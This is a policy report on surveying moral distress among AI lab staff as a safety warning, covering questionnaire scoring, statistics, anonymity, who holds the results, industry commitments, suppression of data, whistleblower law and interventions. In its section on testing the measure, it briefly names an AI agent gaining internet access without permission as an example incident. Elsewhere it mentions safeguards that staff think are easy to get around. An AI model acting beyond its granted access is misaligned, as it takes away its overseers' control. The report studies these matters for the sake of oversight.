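A lab can also check whether the events staff report took place. If three evaluators report that tests were shortened, the lab can look in its test records to see how many days each test took. People can agree that a test took six days when the plan allowed 28, even if they disagree about the chance of human extinction.

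Most of the items include a judgement, such as "less than I thought was safe". Without that judgement, item 1 would describe only a change of schedule, not moral distress. The lab would still have to find out whether the judgement was right.

A list of events can also leave out important ones, so the questionnaire needs space for people to add their own. *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* let people add up to three situations and collected 32 free-text responses. Some described unclear responsibility for patients who moved between services, a problem that none of the 27 standard items exactly covers. A similar problem could arise at a lab when a model passes from a research team to a product team and each assumes the other has tested it.

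### Scoring one respondent

Suppose the evaluator who signed off on the six-day test fills in the questionnaire at the end of a bad quarter. The table shows her frequency and distress ratings in item order.

| Level | Frequency × distress | Score | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | (2 × 4) + (1 × 4) + (0 × 3) + (1 × 1) | 13 of 64 | 3.3 |
| Team | (1 × 3) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 3) | 18 of 48 | 6.0 |
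| Company | (1 × 4) + (4 × 2) + (2 × 2) | 16 of 48 | 5.3 |
| All ten items | | 47 of 160 | 4.7 |

Averaging makes the levels comparable, since the task level has four items and the others have three. Her team-level average is the highest, mostly because she raised safety concerns at least three times and got no answer.

As on the MMD-HP, rare but serious events are hard to see in the total. Signing off on unready work and seeing a release go out before a required check each happened once, so each adds only 4 points. The lab should therefore report how many people experienced each event as well as the totals.

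### A monthly question

A quarterly questionnaire could miss a problem that begins and ends between two rounds. A single question in the style of the Moral Distress Thermometer would take a few seconds to answer each month:

> In the past month, how distressed have you been because something at work seemed wrong and you could not put it right? (0 = not at all, 10 = as distressed as I can imagine)

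The words "seemed wrong" would include people who sense a problem but don't know the right answer. The original Thermometer could miss these people.

Anyone who answers above 0 would then choose the main cause and could add a comment:

- a safety test or check
- a safety concern that nobody answered
- a safety concern I did not raise
- another company decision, such as one about a product or customer
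- workload
- worry about AI in general
- something else

The option about AI in general lets people report their fear of AI, so that it isn't mistaken for a complaint about testing. The options about safety concerns separate people who spoke up from people who stayed silent.

For small teams, the number of people scoring 4 or more is easier to interpret than the average. In the 2026 survey of US physicians, about 14% of the comparison group of workers in other fields scored that high. If the same were true at a lab, a team of nine would usually have one or two such people, or none. It would have four or more in about 3% of months by chance alone, so a lab with 40 such teams would see this in about one team every month. Before treating a cluster of high scores as an alarm, the lab should read what those people gave as the cause.

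### How much can a small team's average show?

Individual scores vary so much that a small team's average is unreliable. Among the nurses in the original American study of the MMD-HP, the standard deviation was about 73 points. The standard error of an average, which is the typical amount by which it varies by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For nine people:

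73 ÷ √9 ≈ 24 points

This applies even if all nine members of the team answer. Their average is an exact summary of what they reported, but it depends partly on who happens to be on the team. The averages of two teams of nine with identical working conditions would differ by more than 34 points about a third of the time.

The next table shows how far an average must rise between two surveys before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The last column assumes that the same people answered both surveys and that their scores on the two have a correlation of 0.7.

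| People answering | Standard error | Rise needed if different people answer | Rise needed if the same people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 24 | 67 | 37 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 | 22 |
| 100 | 7 | 20 | 11 |

These figures are for the MMD-HP, which has a maximum score of 432. If scores on the ten-item questionnaire varied as much relative to its maximum of 160, the standard error for nine people would be about 9 points.

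Surveying the same people repeatedly nearly halves the smallest rise a lab could detect, but for a team of nine that would still be 37 points on the MMD-HP. This is about half the gap in the original study between people considering leaving and everyone else, so a lab would miss many smaller changes that mattered.

Combining teams reduces the noise but can hide a problem in one of them. Suppose the average score in a team of nine rises by 60 points, which the lab would notice if it looked at that team alone. If the lab combines that team with three teams of nine whose scores haven't changed, the average for all 36 people rises by only 15 points. The lab would miss the change, because it can only detect a rise of about 18 points or more in a group that size.

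A lab would do better to group people who share the same possible cause of distress. Everyone who tested a particular model could form one group, even if they work in four departments. If a rushed release distressed them, their scores should rise together. Combining several quarters of data would also reduce the noise but delay the warning.

One very distressed person can also raise a small team's average. Most of the Swedish dietitians had fairly low totals (the median was 71), but a quarter scored above 113. If one person's score rose from 70 to 340, the average for a team of nine would rise by 30 points, which would wrongly suggest that the whole team had become more distressed. The lab still shouldn't dismiss that person as an outlier, because she may be the only one who knows about a missed check.

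A lab needs far fewer people to learn from reports of events. If nobody on a team reported a shortened test last quarter and four of its nine members report one now, the lab can tell where to look without calculating a standard error. Even one report may be enough if someone can check it against the records.

### How small can a group be and stay anonymous?

Small groups also make it easier to guess who said what, so a lab could withhold results for any group with fewer than, say, eight responses. That number is a compromise, and it would often exclude the results of the small safety teams whose views matter most. If 80% of a nine-person team answered, there would be only about seven responses, and the lab would withhold the team's results.

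A minimum group size does not fully protect anonymity either. Suppose a lab reports an average score of 40 for a department of 20 people and 38 for the 19 who are in its main team. The department's scores add up to 800 and the team's to 722, so the remaining person must have scored 78. Whoever prepares the reports has to look for overlapping groups like these and withhold one of the two results.

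The answers themselves can also identify someone. If only two people could approve a particular release, and the report shows that one person approved work that was not ready, their manager has a good chance of guessing who it was. For such items, the lab could publish only a company-wide count while an outside investigator looks into the details.

Anonymity also conflicts with tracking individuals over time, because someone has to link each person's answers. An outside organisation could give each employee a random code and keep the list matching codes to names. The lab would see how a group's scores changed but not the codes. Staff would have to trust the organisation, and some would probably still hesitate to answer honestly.

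### Records to compare with the answers

Other records can support or contradict survey results, and most are harder to distort than a questionnaire rating. Asking for a transfer, for example, has consequences for the employee. Each record can also have explanations other than moral distress.

| Record | Possible warning | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to transfer off a project | Several people ask to leave the same project within a few weeks | A more exciting project has just started |
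| Recorded objections and their outcomes | Objections pile up without a written answer | A new form has made it easier to object |
| Refused sign-offs | One person refuses to approve a test and a colleague approves it instead | The colleague had newer results |
| Exit interviews | People leaving different teams describe the same obstacle | They have discussed it and repeat one another's account |
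| Response rates by team | A team's rate falls from 90% to 50% | The survey arrived during a deadline |

Exit interviews are the easiest of these measures to distort, because departing staff who need a reference have a reason to be polite. An outside interviewer could speak to former staff again six months after they leave, when they have less to lose.

How a lab handles recorded objections matters more than how many it receives. The log should show the date, the objection, who decided, what they decided and why. A team with 12 objections that all got reasoned answers may be working better than a team with two that got none, even if managers rejected most of the 12.

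A lab could compare the number of objections staff record with their level of moral distress. If both rise, staff are probably speaking up and meeting opposition. If distress rises but nobody records an objection, staff may be keeping their concerns to themselves.

Records can also reveal a problem that staff have grown used to, such as safety tests that keep getting shorter while distress scores stay flat.

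### How could a lab find out whether the measure works?

The lab should first check whether staff understand the items and think they cover the right problems. An adapted scale needs this check even if the original was good. Baysal and colleagues found that no qualitative research supported the choice of items in the version of the MMD-HP for vets. The dietitian researchers held three interviews in which people thought aloud while completing the survey, then ran a pilot. They changed some instructions but none of the 27 items. A lab with ten new items would need more interviews, perhaps 15 to 20, with evaluators, engineers, product staff and managers.

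Managers may need their own version. The vets' scale has one form for practice owners and another for employees, which adds three items about pressure from superiors and lack of support. Similarly, an item about the person who sets a lab's release date wouldn't make sense for the executive who sets it.

The lab should also test whether the task, team and company items really form three groups. Until someone tests this, the groups are only a convenient way to organize the items. Even the MMD-HP's established groups fit the dietitians' answers poorly, scoring 0.79 on a fit index where researchers usually want at least 0.90.

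Next, the lab should write down a prediction before it sees the results, and give a copy to someone outside the company. Otherwise it could search through ten items and dozens of teams after an accident until something looked like a warning. A prediction might read:

> Teams whose frequency ratings for items 1, 3 and 6 rise in one quarter will have more incidents and near misses per 100 test runs in the next quarter, after allowing for their past incidents.

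Controlling for earlier incidents matters because an incident can distress a team, and a team that has had one may be likely to have another. The study of American nuclear plants did not do this.

The lab must also define incidents and near misses in advance. An incident could be an agent gaining internet access without permission, and a near miss could be an attempt that a safeguard blocked. Counting only staff reports would be misleading, because a team that is good at reporting will seem to have more near misses. Automated logs and checks by outsiders would help correct for this. The people who classify the incidents should not know the teams' survey scores.

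One lab probably has too few teams to test convincingly whether distress scores predict later incidents. The correlation between a group's safety climate and its later injuries was −0.24. If the true correlation between distress scores and later incidents were equally strong, but positive, a study would need about 134 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A lab with 40 teams would have only about a one-in-three chance. Following the 40 teams for several quarters would help, but less than adding teams would, because a team's results tend to be similar from one quarter to the next.

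Four labs with 40 teams each could provide enough data if they used the same survey questions and the same definition of an incident. They could send anonymised results to an outside research group, which would compare each team's results with its own earlier ones and publish the combined findings without ranking the labs. Labs may worry about revealing incidents to competitors, so the group should have no power to release any single lab's figures.

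The labs should also agree on what result would count as failure. If scores from enough teams did not predict incidents after two years, the labs should stop calling the survey an early warning, though they might still want to run it for the sake of their staff.

### Who should hold the results?

Human resources departments are a poor choice to be in charge of this survey, even though they usually run staff surveys and know how to handle personal data. When Mid Staffordshire handed its staff survey to human resources, a warning about patient care was treated as a staffing matter. Human resources also deals with pay, discipline and dismissals, so an employee might reasonably not want it to know that she thinks a release was unsafe.

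A safety committee inside the company would understand the answers better because its members would know what a six-day test leaves out. They could also check the records the same afternoon. However, some answers may be about the committee's own decisions, and its members may report to the executive who wants the release.

Board members have the authority to challenge that executive, but they may meet only a few times a year and depend on managers for information. An outside auditor is less involved in the company's internal politics but knows less about its work, and may want the company to hire it again.

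The best arrangement would divide these jobs. An outside organisation would collect the answers and keep the names. It would send the same group results to the internal safety team and to a committee of independent board members on the same day, so that neither could withhold them from the other. Human resources would receive only what it needed to deal with workload and staff welfare. The outside organisation's contract should allow it to report bad results, and only the board committee should be able to end that contract.

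### What did the companies promise in 2026?

Six large AI companies have already promised to set up most of these bodies. On 29 September 2026 they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
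2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

In December the companies agreed on dates. According to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each would form its team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

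These published commitments concern models and controls, and none mentions a staff survey, moral distress or a count of overruled objections. But an auditor who wants to know whether a control works would have good reason to ask the people who use it. For example, a rule might require four weeks of testing, and the files might contain a signed form for every release, but perhaps only the evaluators know that they signed some of the forms after six days.

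The companies can ignore this suggestion, and nobody could easily force them to keep even the promises they have made. Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

It is also unclear who should audit a lab. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a lab's controls and then assess them, or agree to examine so little that it was unlikely to find anything. She wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to face independent reviews of their work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor makes a similar argument and says that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting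 careful ones. Both work for companies that could gain business from stricter rules, but the gaps they describe would matter for a staff survey too, because a lab could hire a firm that agreed not to speak to staff.

A government body could hold the combined data from several labs instead. It would not depend on them for fees, but it might face political pressure. The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), its officials have been reporting informally to a White House office, and this has raised concerns about its independence. Lab employees who had criticised a release that the government supported might not want their answers kept there. A university or nonprofit research group would be a safer choice, provided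 the labs did not control its funding.

The new board committees could ask for a first survey at their opening meetings. Each team's new scores are compared mainly with its past ones, so a lab that waits until after an accident to survey its staff will never know what they would have reported before it.

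## How could the data be suppressed or distorted?

Even a well-designed survey can miss distress if the people who handle it would rather not find any. Managers have to agree to ask the question, staff have to answer honestly, an analyst has to group the answers, and someone has to pass the results to those who can act on them. A bad result can be lost at any of these steps, often without anyone lying.

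### Asking the wrong question, or none

A lab can most easily avoid a bad survey result by not running a survey. Companies seldom leave evidence of that choice, so the clearest cases are ones where someone else tried to ask the question. In 2021 The Verge reported that Apple had shut down several surveys its employees were using to compare their pay, objecting partly to the personal information they collected. The closest case in the AI industry is a cease-and-desist letter that, according to Transformer, one company sent to AIWI over a campaign about whistleblowing channels. Neither case concerned moral distress, and there seems to be no record of a lab refusing to measure it.

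A company can also ask about distress but not its causes. If a survey asks "How often did you feel overwhelmed this month?", the evaluator who signed off on the six-day test might answer "very often", and so might a colleague with a newborn. The lab might offer them both counselling without changing the test schedule. Managers can choose such a question without a bad motive, since standard wellbeing questionnaires are easy to buy and let a company compare itself with others.

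There seems to be no documented case of an employer using a wellbeing question to hide a danger. The Mid Staffordshire board made a related mistake after the survey, when it handed answers about care to human resources.

### Why might lab staff stay silent?

Employees at AI labs often receive much of their pay as equity that becomes theirs in instalments. Suppose the evaluator was promised $2 million of equity over four years and has worked at the lab for one. If the lab dismisses her, she loses the remaining $1.5 million. Even if she sees only a 1% chance that an honest answer would get her dismissed, her expected loss from answering honestly is $15,000, and she gains nothing personally.

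She might not get the equity back by suing, either. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that American case law on unvested equity is unsettled. They also warn that employees who depend on a work visa have an extra reason to keep quiet.

Only a few companies train frontier models, so the person who reads an employee's next job application may know her current manager. Fears of blacklisting and lost shares were leading reasons for silence in the Movchan Agency poll, although that poll is weak evidence.

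Confidentiality duties can also suppress answers, because staff may not know what they are allowed to say. OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. An evaluator might reasonably wonder whether she can tell an outside survey company how long the lab tested an unreleased model.

Breaking a non-disparagement agreement can be expensive. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) recounts the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta employee who had signed one with the company. A British member of Parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order Meta had obtained against her. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

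Some people will keep quiet out of loyalty rather than fear. An employee who believes her lab is more careful than its rivals may worry that a leaked score would help those rivals. Anonymity would not change her mind, because she is trying to protect the company, not herself.

A few missing or understated answers can change a small team's average a lot. Suppose nine evaluators would honestly score 8, 8, 7, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 on the Moral Distress Thermometer, an average of 3.7. If the two who would score 8 don't answer, the average falls to 2.4. If the one who would score 7 also reports a 3 out of caution, it falls to 1.9. The team would look calm to the lab, although a third of its members were badly distressed.

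### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which they had already earned. Employees who leave a company usually lose only their unvested equity.

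Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying of the threat to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then obtained leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that they showed Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. The documents made his account harder to believe, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the terms.

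On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company released most of them from their promises not to disparage it, keeping only the agreements in which it had made the same promise in return. OpenAI also removed the language from its exit paperwork, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the distress it had caused.

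On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat lists the four things they asked of AI companies:

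1. Do not enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or retaliate against it.
2. Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

In July whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for raising concerns with federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that they also alleged the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures.

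If Altman is right that OpenAI never took back any equity, the company never carried out its threat, and an auditor who counted penalised employees would have found none. The agreements also make the public record of earlier departures unreliable, because someone who left in 2023 and said nothing may have been content or may have kept quiet because they had signed one.

### A disputed dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, about three months after Altman announced the ChatGPT "adult mode" that she opposed. TechSpot reports that the company gave sex discrimination against a male colleague as the reason, not her objections. She denies the discrimination, as Landymore also reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised child safety concerns within weeks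 of her dismissal.

Nothing published shows which account is right. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation sends a message to everyone still at the company. That could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because her former colleagues mostly can't check it either. But a company also has to be able to dismiss a critic who really has mistreated someone. The effect on a staff survey would depend more on what her colleagues believe than on which account is right.

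### From answers to published results

After a survey, an analyst can hide a problem by combining a distressed team's answers with those of several calm teams. Anonymity rules sometimes require combining teams, but managers could also choose the groups after seeing the scores. If a lab reported teams of eight or more last year and raises the minimum to 15 this year, a nine-person evaluation team disappears from the report, and the change will look like an improvement in privacy. Boeing's survey on undue pressure combined staff who worked on different airliners, though nobody has shown that Boeing did this to hide anything. Fixing the groups before the survey would remove most of the temptation to choose groups that hide bad scores.

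Lawyers may be able to keep the answers from outsiders. In the 1970s the chief lawyer of Upjohn, an American drug company, sent managers a questionnaire about possible bribes to foreign officials. The tax authorities demanded to see the responses, but in 1981 the US Supreme Court ruled that attorney–client privilege protected the responses from disclosure, because the managers had given them so that the company could get legal advice. Privilege covers what people tell the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so the government could still question the managers.

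A lab could try the same approach by having its lawyers commission the distress survey, though its claim to privilege would be weaker for a routine safety survey than Upjohn's was for its investigation. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a company that expects its survey to be quoted in a lawsuit may decide not to run one. Largely for this reason, American hospitals have had a privilege for some patient-safety information since 2005, but in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled against a hospital that had used it to withhold incident reports from an injured patient's family. No AI lab is known to have claimed privilege over a staff survey.

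Results can also lose their meaning as managers pass them upwards. In an invented example, an analyst writes, "Four of nine evaluators say we shortened a test to an unsafe length." The head of evaluation, who agreed to the shorter test, changes this to "Some evaluators felt time pressure before launch." The board then reads that "workload remains a challenge in some teams". Each version is true, but only the first mentions the unsafe test. Results can stay inside the company too, as Boeing's survey did until a whistleblower revealed it.

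Aviation provides the best-documented case of an organisation refusing to publish a safety survey. In the early 2000s NASA interviewed more than 20,000 pilots by telephone about near collisions, bird strikes and other dangers. When the Associated Press asked for the results, NASA refused, partly because publication might harm public confidence in airlines and their "commercial welfare". The refusal became public in 2007, Congress objected, and NASA released a heavily edited version on 31 December. Its administrator, Michael Griffin, also doubted that the data were reliable. He may have been right, but NASA could have published them with that warning.

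An organisation can also publish only its good numbers. Boeing's chief executive, for example, gave Congress the share of employees who understood how to report pressure, which was less troubling than the share who had felt it. If a lab's questionnaire had ten items, each equally likely to improve or worsen independently of the others, at least one would improve 99.9% of the time, so the lab would almost always have a good result to publish. The only protection is to decide in advance which figures to publish.

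### When a low score becomes a target

A measure usually becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it in one direction, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. This happened at the US veterans' health service in Phoenix, Arizona, where waiting times were one factor in managers' awards and pay rises. In 2014 the service's inspector general compared the hospital's figures with the records of 226 patients. The hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but these patients had waited 115 days on average. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

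Distress scores would be even easier to manipulate than waiting times. Suppose a lab promises a manager a bonus if her team's average stays below 2.5. One of her nine evaluators scores 9 because of the six-day test, and the other eight score 2, so the average is 2.8. The manager could restore the four-week test, which would delay the release. Or she could move the distressed evaluator to another project, which would cut the average to 2.0. She could also remind the team about the bonus just before the survey, or schedule the survey for the week after a holiday.

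Removing a distressed employee to lower a team's distress score is worse than doing nothing, because that person is the most likely to object to the next short test. A lab should therefore not base managers' pay or promotions on distress scores. Managers will still feel some pressure to lower the scores, since they will want to look good to the board.

Regulation could create a similar incentive for whole companies. One sign of a healthy risk culture in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. This is a sensible sign to look for, but a company that wants to impress a regulator would have a reason to get a good result whether or not its staff were really comfortable.

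### Staff could exaggerate

Employees might also use a survey to campaign. Suppose a department of 36 people has an average score of 2, and nine of them want the lab to drop a military contract. If those nine agree to answer 10 instead of 2, the department's average doubles to 4. Some of them may really be distressed about the contract, but the number would no longer measure how distressed they are.

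There seems to be no documented case of staff exaggerating their answers to a moral distress survey as a way to campaign. They also have more effective ways to do so, such as the public statement that 1,300 lab employees signed in July 2026. Still, the risk would grow if a high score automatically delayed a release, because a few people could then hold one up by overstating their distress.

Staff can exaggerate their distress ratings more easily than their answers to questions about events, because the lab can check those answers against its records. But managers could wrongly dismiss a real alarm as a coordinated campaign to inflate scores, because staff who had seen the same dangerous test would also report more distress at the same time. Managers who suspect a campaign should therefore check the records before dismissing the scores.

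### What do the labs' policies promise?

An employee whose survey answer revealed her identity would first look to her employer's rules for protection. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026, provides an anonymous reporting line and bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith (OpenAI, 2026). The company says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous caller. Staff may also go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first.

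The policy treats misconduct very differently from concerns about the safety of AI:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaking a law or company policy, or endangering people in the workplace | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| What happens | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | The compliance team consults experts; this is not "a formal investigation" |
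| Time limits | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days | None stated |
| Possible results | A finding on whether someone broke the rules, and possibly discipline | Referral to senior leaders or a safety committee, or a conclusion that the right people made a business decision |

The evaluator's complaint about her six-day test would probably count as an AI safety concern, since the policy's examples include gaps in launch processes. The compliance team might send it to the board's safety committee, or it might close the matter after finding that the executives who set the release date knew how short the test was. OpenAI reasons that people can disagree about safety in good faith, which is true. But for someone distressed by the decision itself, the policy guarantees only a review of who decided and what they knew, and not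 of whether they were right.

The ban on retaliation also doesn't cover "honest feedback or performance management". Any employer would need such an exception, but the evaluator is worried about her next performance review.

Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy is narrower. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more capable models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic posted an updated version in March 2026. An unsafe practice that the Responsible Scaling Policy allows would seem to fall outside the whistleblowing policy. xAI has a whistleblowing policy but had not made it public when it answered a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

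A good whistleblowing policy may not reassure employees who have never read it. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy. It also warns that internal policies usually create no legally enforceable rights, because American employment contracts tend to leave the company free to dismiss people.

AIWI adds that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation, since people who reported internally account for more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. The figure alone doesn't show this. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally, they could account for 90% of the cases even if each faced a lower risk than other whistleblowers.

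### Does the law protect an honest answer?

Dangerous but legal practices are the hardest for whistleblower law to cover. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, though New York's goes further. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that California's main whistleblower statute has the same limit. It gives the example of a company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get around, and releases the model anyway. It is highly uncertain whether this release would be illegal.

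Three newer sets of rules deal more directly with AI.

**California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) says the law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects staff who report a breach of the law or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

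SB 53's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An evaluator would probably qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice the same problem might not.

**The EU's rules** combine the AI Act with a 2019 directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law, or acts that are technically legal but defeat the law's purpose. The AI Act's safety requirements apply to companies that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model they deploy in the EU. Enforcement starts in August 2026, according to METR (2026). The requirements include evaluating models, so a test that was much too short might itself be a breach. The main limitation is that most employees of the American labs don't work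 in the EU.

**The AI Whistleblower Protection Act** would fill much of the gap in American whistleblower protection, but Congress has not passed it. Senator Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to a committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act in August.

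The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from removing that protection by contract. It would not protect people who go to the press, and Gitau and colleagues warn that it may leave out staff of independent organisations that test a lab's models.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold accept that a law could be too broad and let disgruntled employees take secrets to competitors. They think the federal bill avoids this because it protects only reports to suitable officials or within the company.

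None of the three clearly covers an honest survey answer about a practice that is unsafe but legal. Suppose the evaluator writes in the comment box, "We had six days for a test that needed four weeks, and I signed anyway." If the lab had promised four weeks in a published safety framework, she would be reporting a likely breach of SB 53. If it had promised nothing, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the short test created a catastrophic danger. Circling 8 on the Thermometer would probably not count as a report, because the number contains no information about a danger.

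Whether an answer is legally protected also depends on who reads it. Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect internal reports to people with certain kinds of authority, such as a supervisor or someone who can investigate. An outside survey company might not have that authority, even though staff would trust it more.

Another difficulty is that the federal bill protects reports about a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger. If the lab first learned of the danger from her survey answer, its lawyers could argue that it had not yet had a chance to respond. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove that wording because it would give employers a ready-made defence.

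Anonymity also complicates any later lawsuit. To prove that the lab punished her for her answer, the evaluator would have to show that someone there knew or suspected it was hers. Hiding her identity well makes retaliation less likely, but also harder to prove if her manager guesses correctly.

A lab could solve much of this without waiting for Congress by writing into employment contracts that a survey answer counts as a protected safety concern, that the survey company is an approved recipient, and that confidentiality duties do not stop staff from answering the survey. Employees could enforce these terms more easily than a policy, and the lab could not quietly rewrite them after a bad result.

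## What should follow when distress rises?

An employer can respond to moral distress by changing how people cope, through counselling, resilience training or mindfulness classes. It can also change the situation they face, through extra staff, longer tests, authority to stop unsafe work and a duty to answer objections.

Counselling staff and changing the situation that distresses them can both lower a distress score, but only changing the situation removes the hazard. If the evaluator who signed off on the six-day test sees a counsellor, she may sleep better, which is a good enough reason to offer counselling. But the next test will still take six days, so the lab can't conclude anything about safety from a lower score.

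### Distress can fall while the danger stays

*Interventions to mitigate moral distress*, a systematic review by Morley, Field and colleagues (2021), describes a Swiss study in which 166 nursing students rated their distress about four written cases, heard a 30-minute lecture on the difference between morally complex and morally wrong situations, and then rated the same cases again. Distress fell modestly for three of the four cases, although the cases themselves had not changed.

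An Iranian trial from the same review supports the same conclusion in a real hospital. Researchers gave 30 heart nurses two four-hour workshops on moral distress and gave another 30 no training. Two months later, average distress had fallen from 4.4 to 3.0 among the trained nurses and risen from 4.7 to 5.2 among the others. Both groups worked on the same unit, so a safer unit probably doesn't explain the gap. The trained nurses may have handled some of their own cases better, but they had the same staffing and doctors as the others.

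Even reports of how often something happens can change after a programme aimed at staff. Cancer nurses at an American hospital received yoga classes, mindfulness training, debriefings with a grief counsellor, and a bag containing lavender, chocolate and tissues. The researchers reported only one improvement, a fall from 81% to 44% in how often nurses saw colleagues give patients or families false hope. The doctors may have become more honest, or the nurses less inclined to notice. Only 28 nurses answered before the programme and 18 afterwards, and Morley and colleagues criticise the researchers for reporting results selectively. A lab should therefore check even frequency ratings against its records.

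Staff also find their own ways of coping, which can hide a problem from the organisation. One interviewee in *Investigating Moral Distress in Clinical Research Professionals* doubted that a doctor running a study was doing the full physical examinations he or she signed for. The interviewee thought complaining was useless and began questioning patients about their symptoms before the doctor saw them. This may have caught some problems, but the interviewee could not listen to the patients' hearts and lungs, and the signed forms still looked complete. Similarly, an evaluator at an AI lab who quietly runs extra tests at weekends may catch some problems but would hide the gaps in the lab's official testing.

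Even if the lab restores the four-week test, the evaluator may stay distressed for months because of moral residue. So the lab should check whether it has fixed the problem by counting the days of testing before the next release.

### What have hospitals tried?

Hospitals have mostly tried to help staff cope or speak up. *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals* (Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies of attempts to reduce moral distress. In 24 of them, the main aim was to support people while they faced a moral problem, for example with ethics training, and in seven it was to help them recover afterwards. Prevention was the main aim in only one study, in which a hospital changed its policy so that nurses could call in palliative care specialists themselves.

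That policy most closely matches giving an evaluator the power to order an independent review, but it is not among the programmes that clearly reduced moral distress in the review. The review also left out changes in staffing or policy that nobody had presented as a response to moral distress, so it underestimates how often hospitals fix the causes of moral distress. *Caring for Caregivers*, which reviews research on moral injury in burn teams, reports that more targeted programmes have limited effect without safe staffing.

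Four of the 32 studies were randomised trials:

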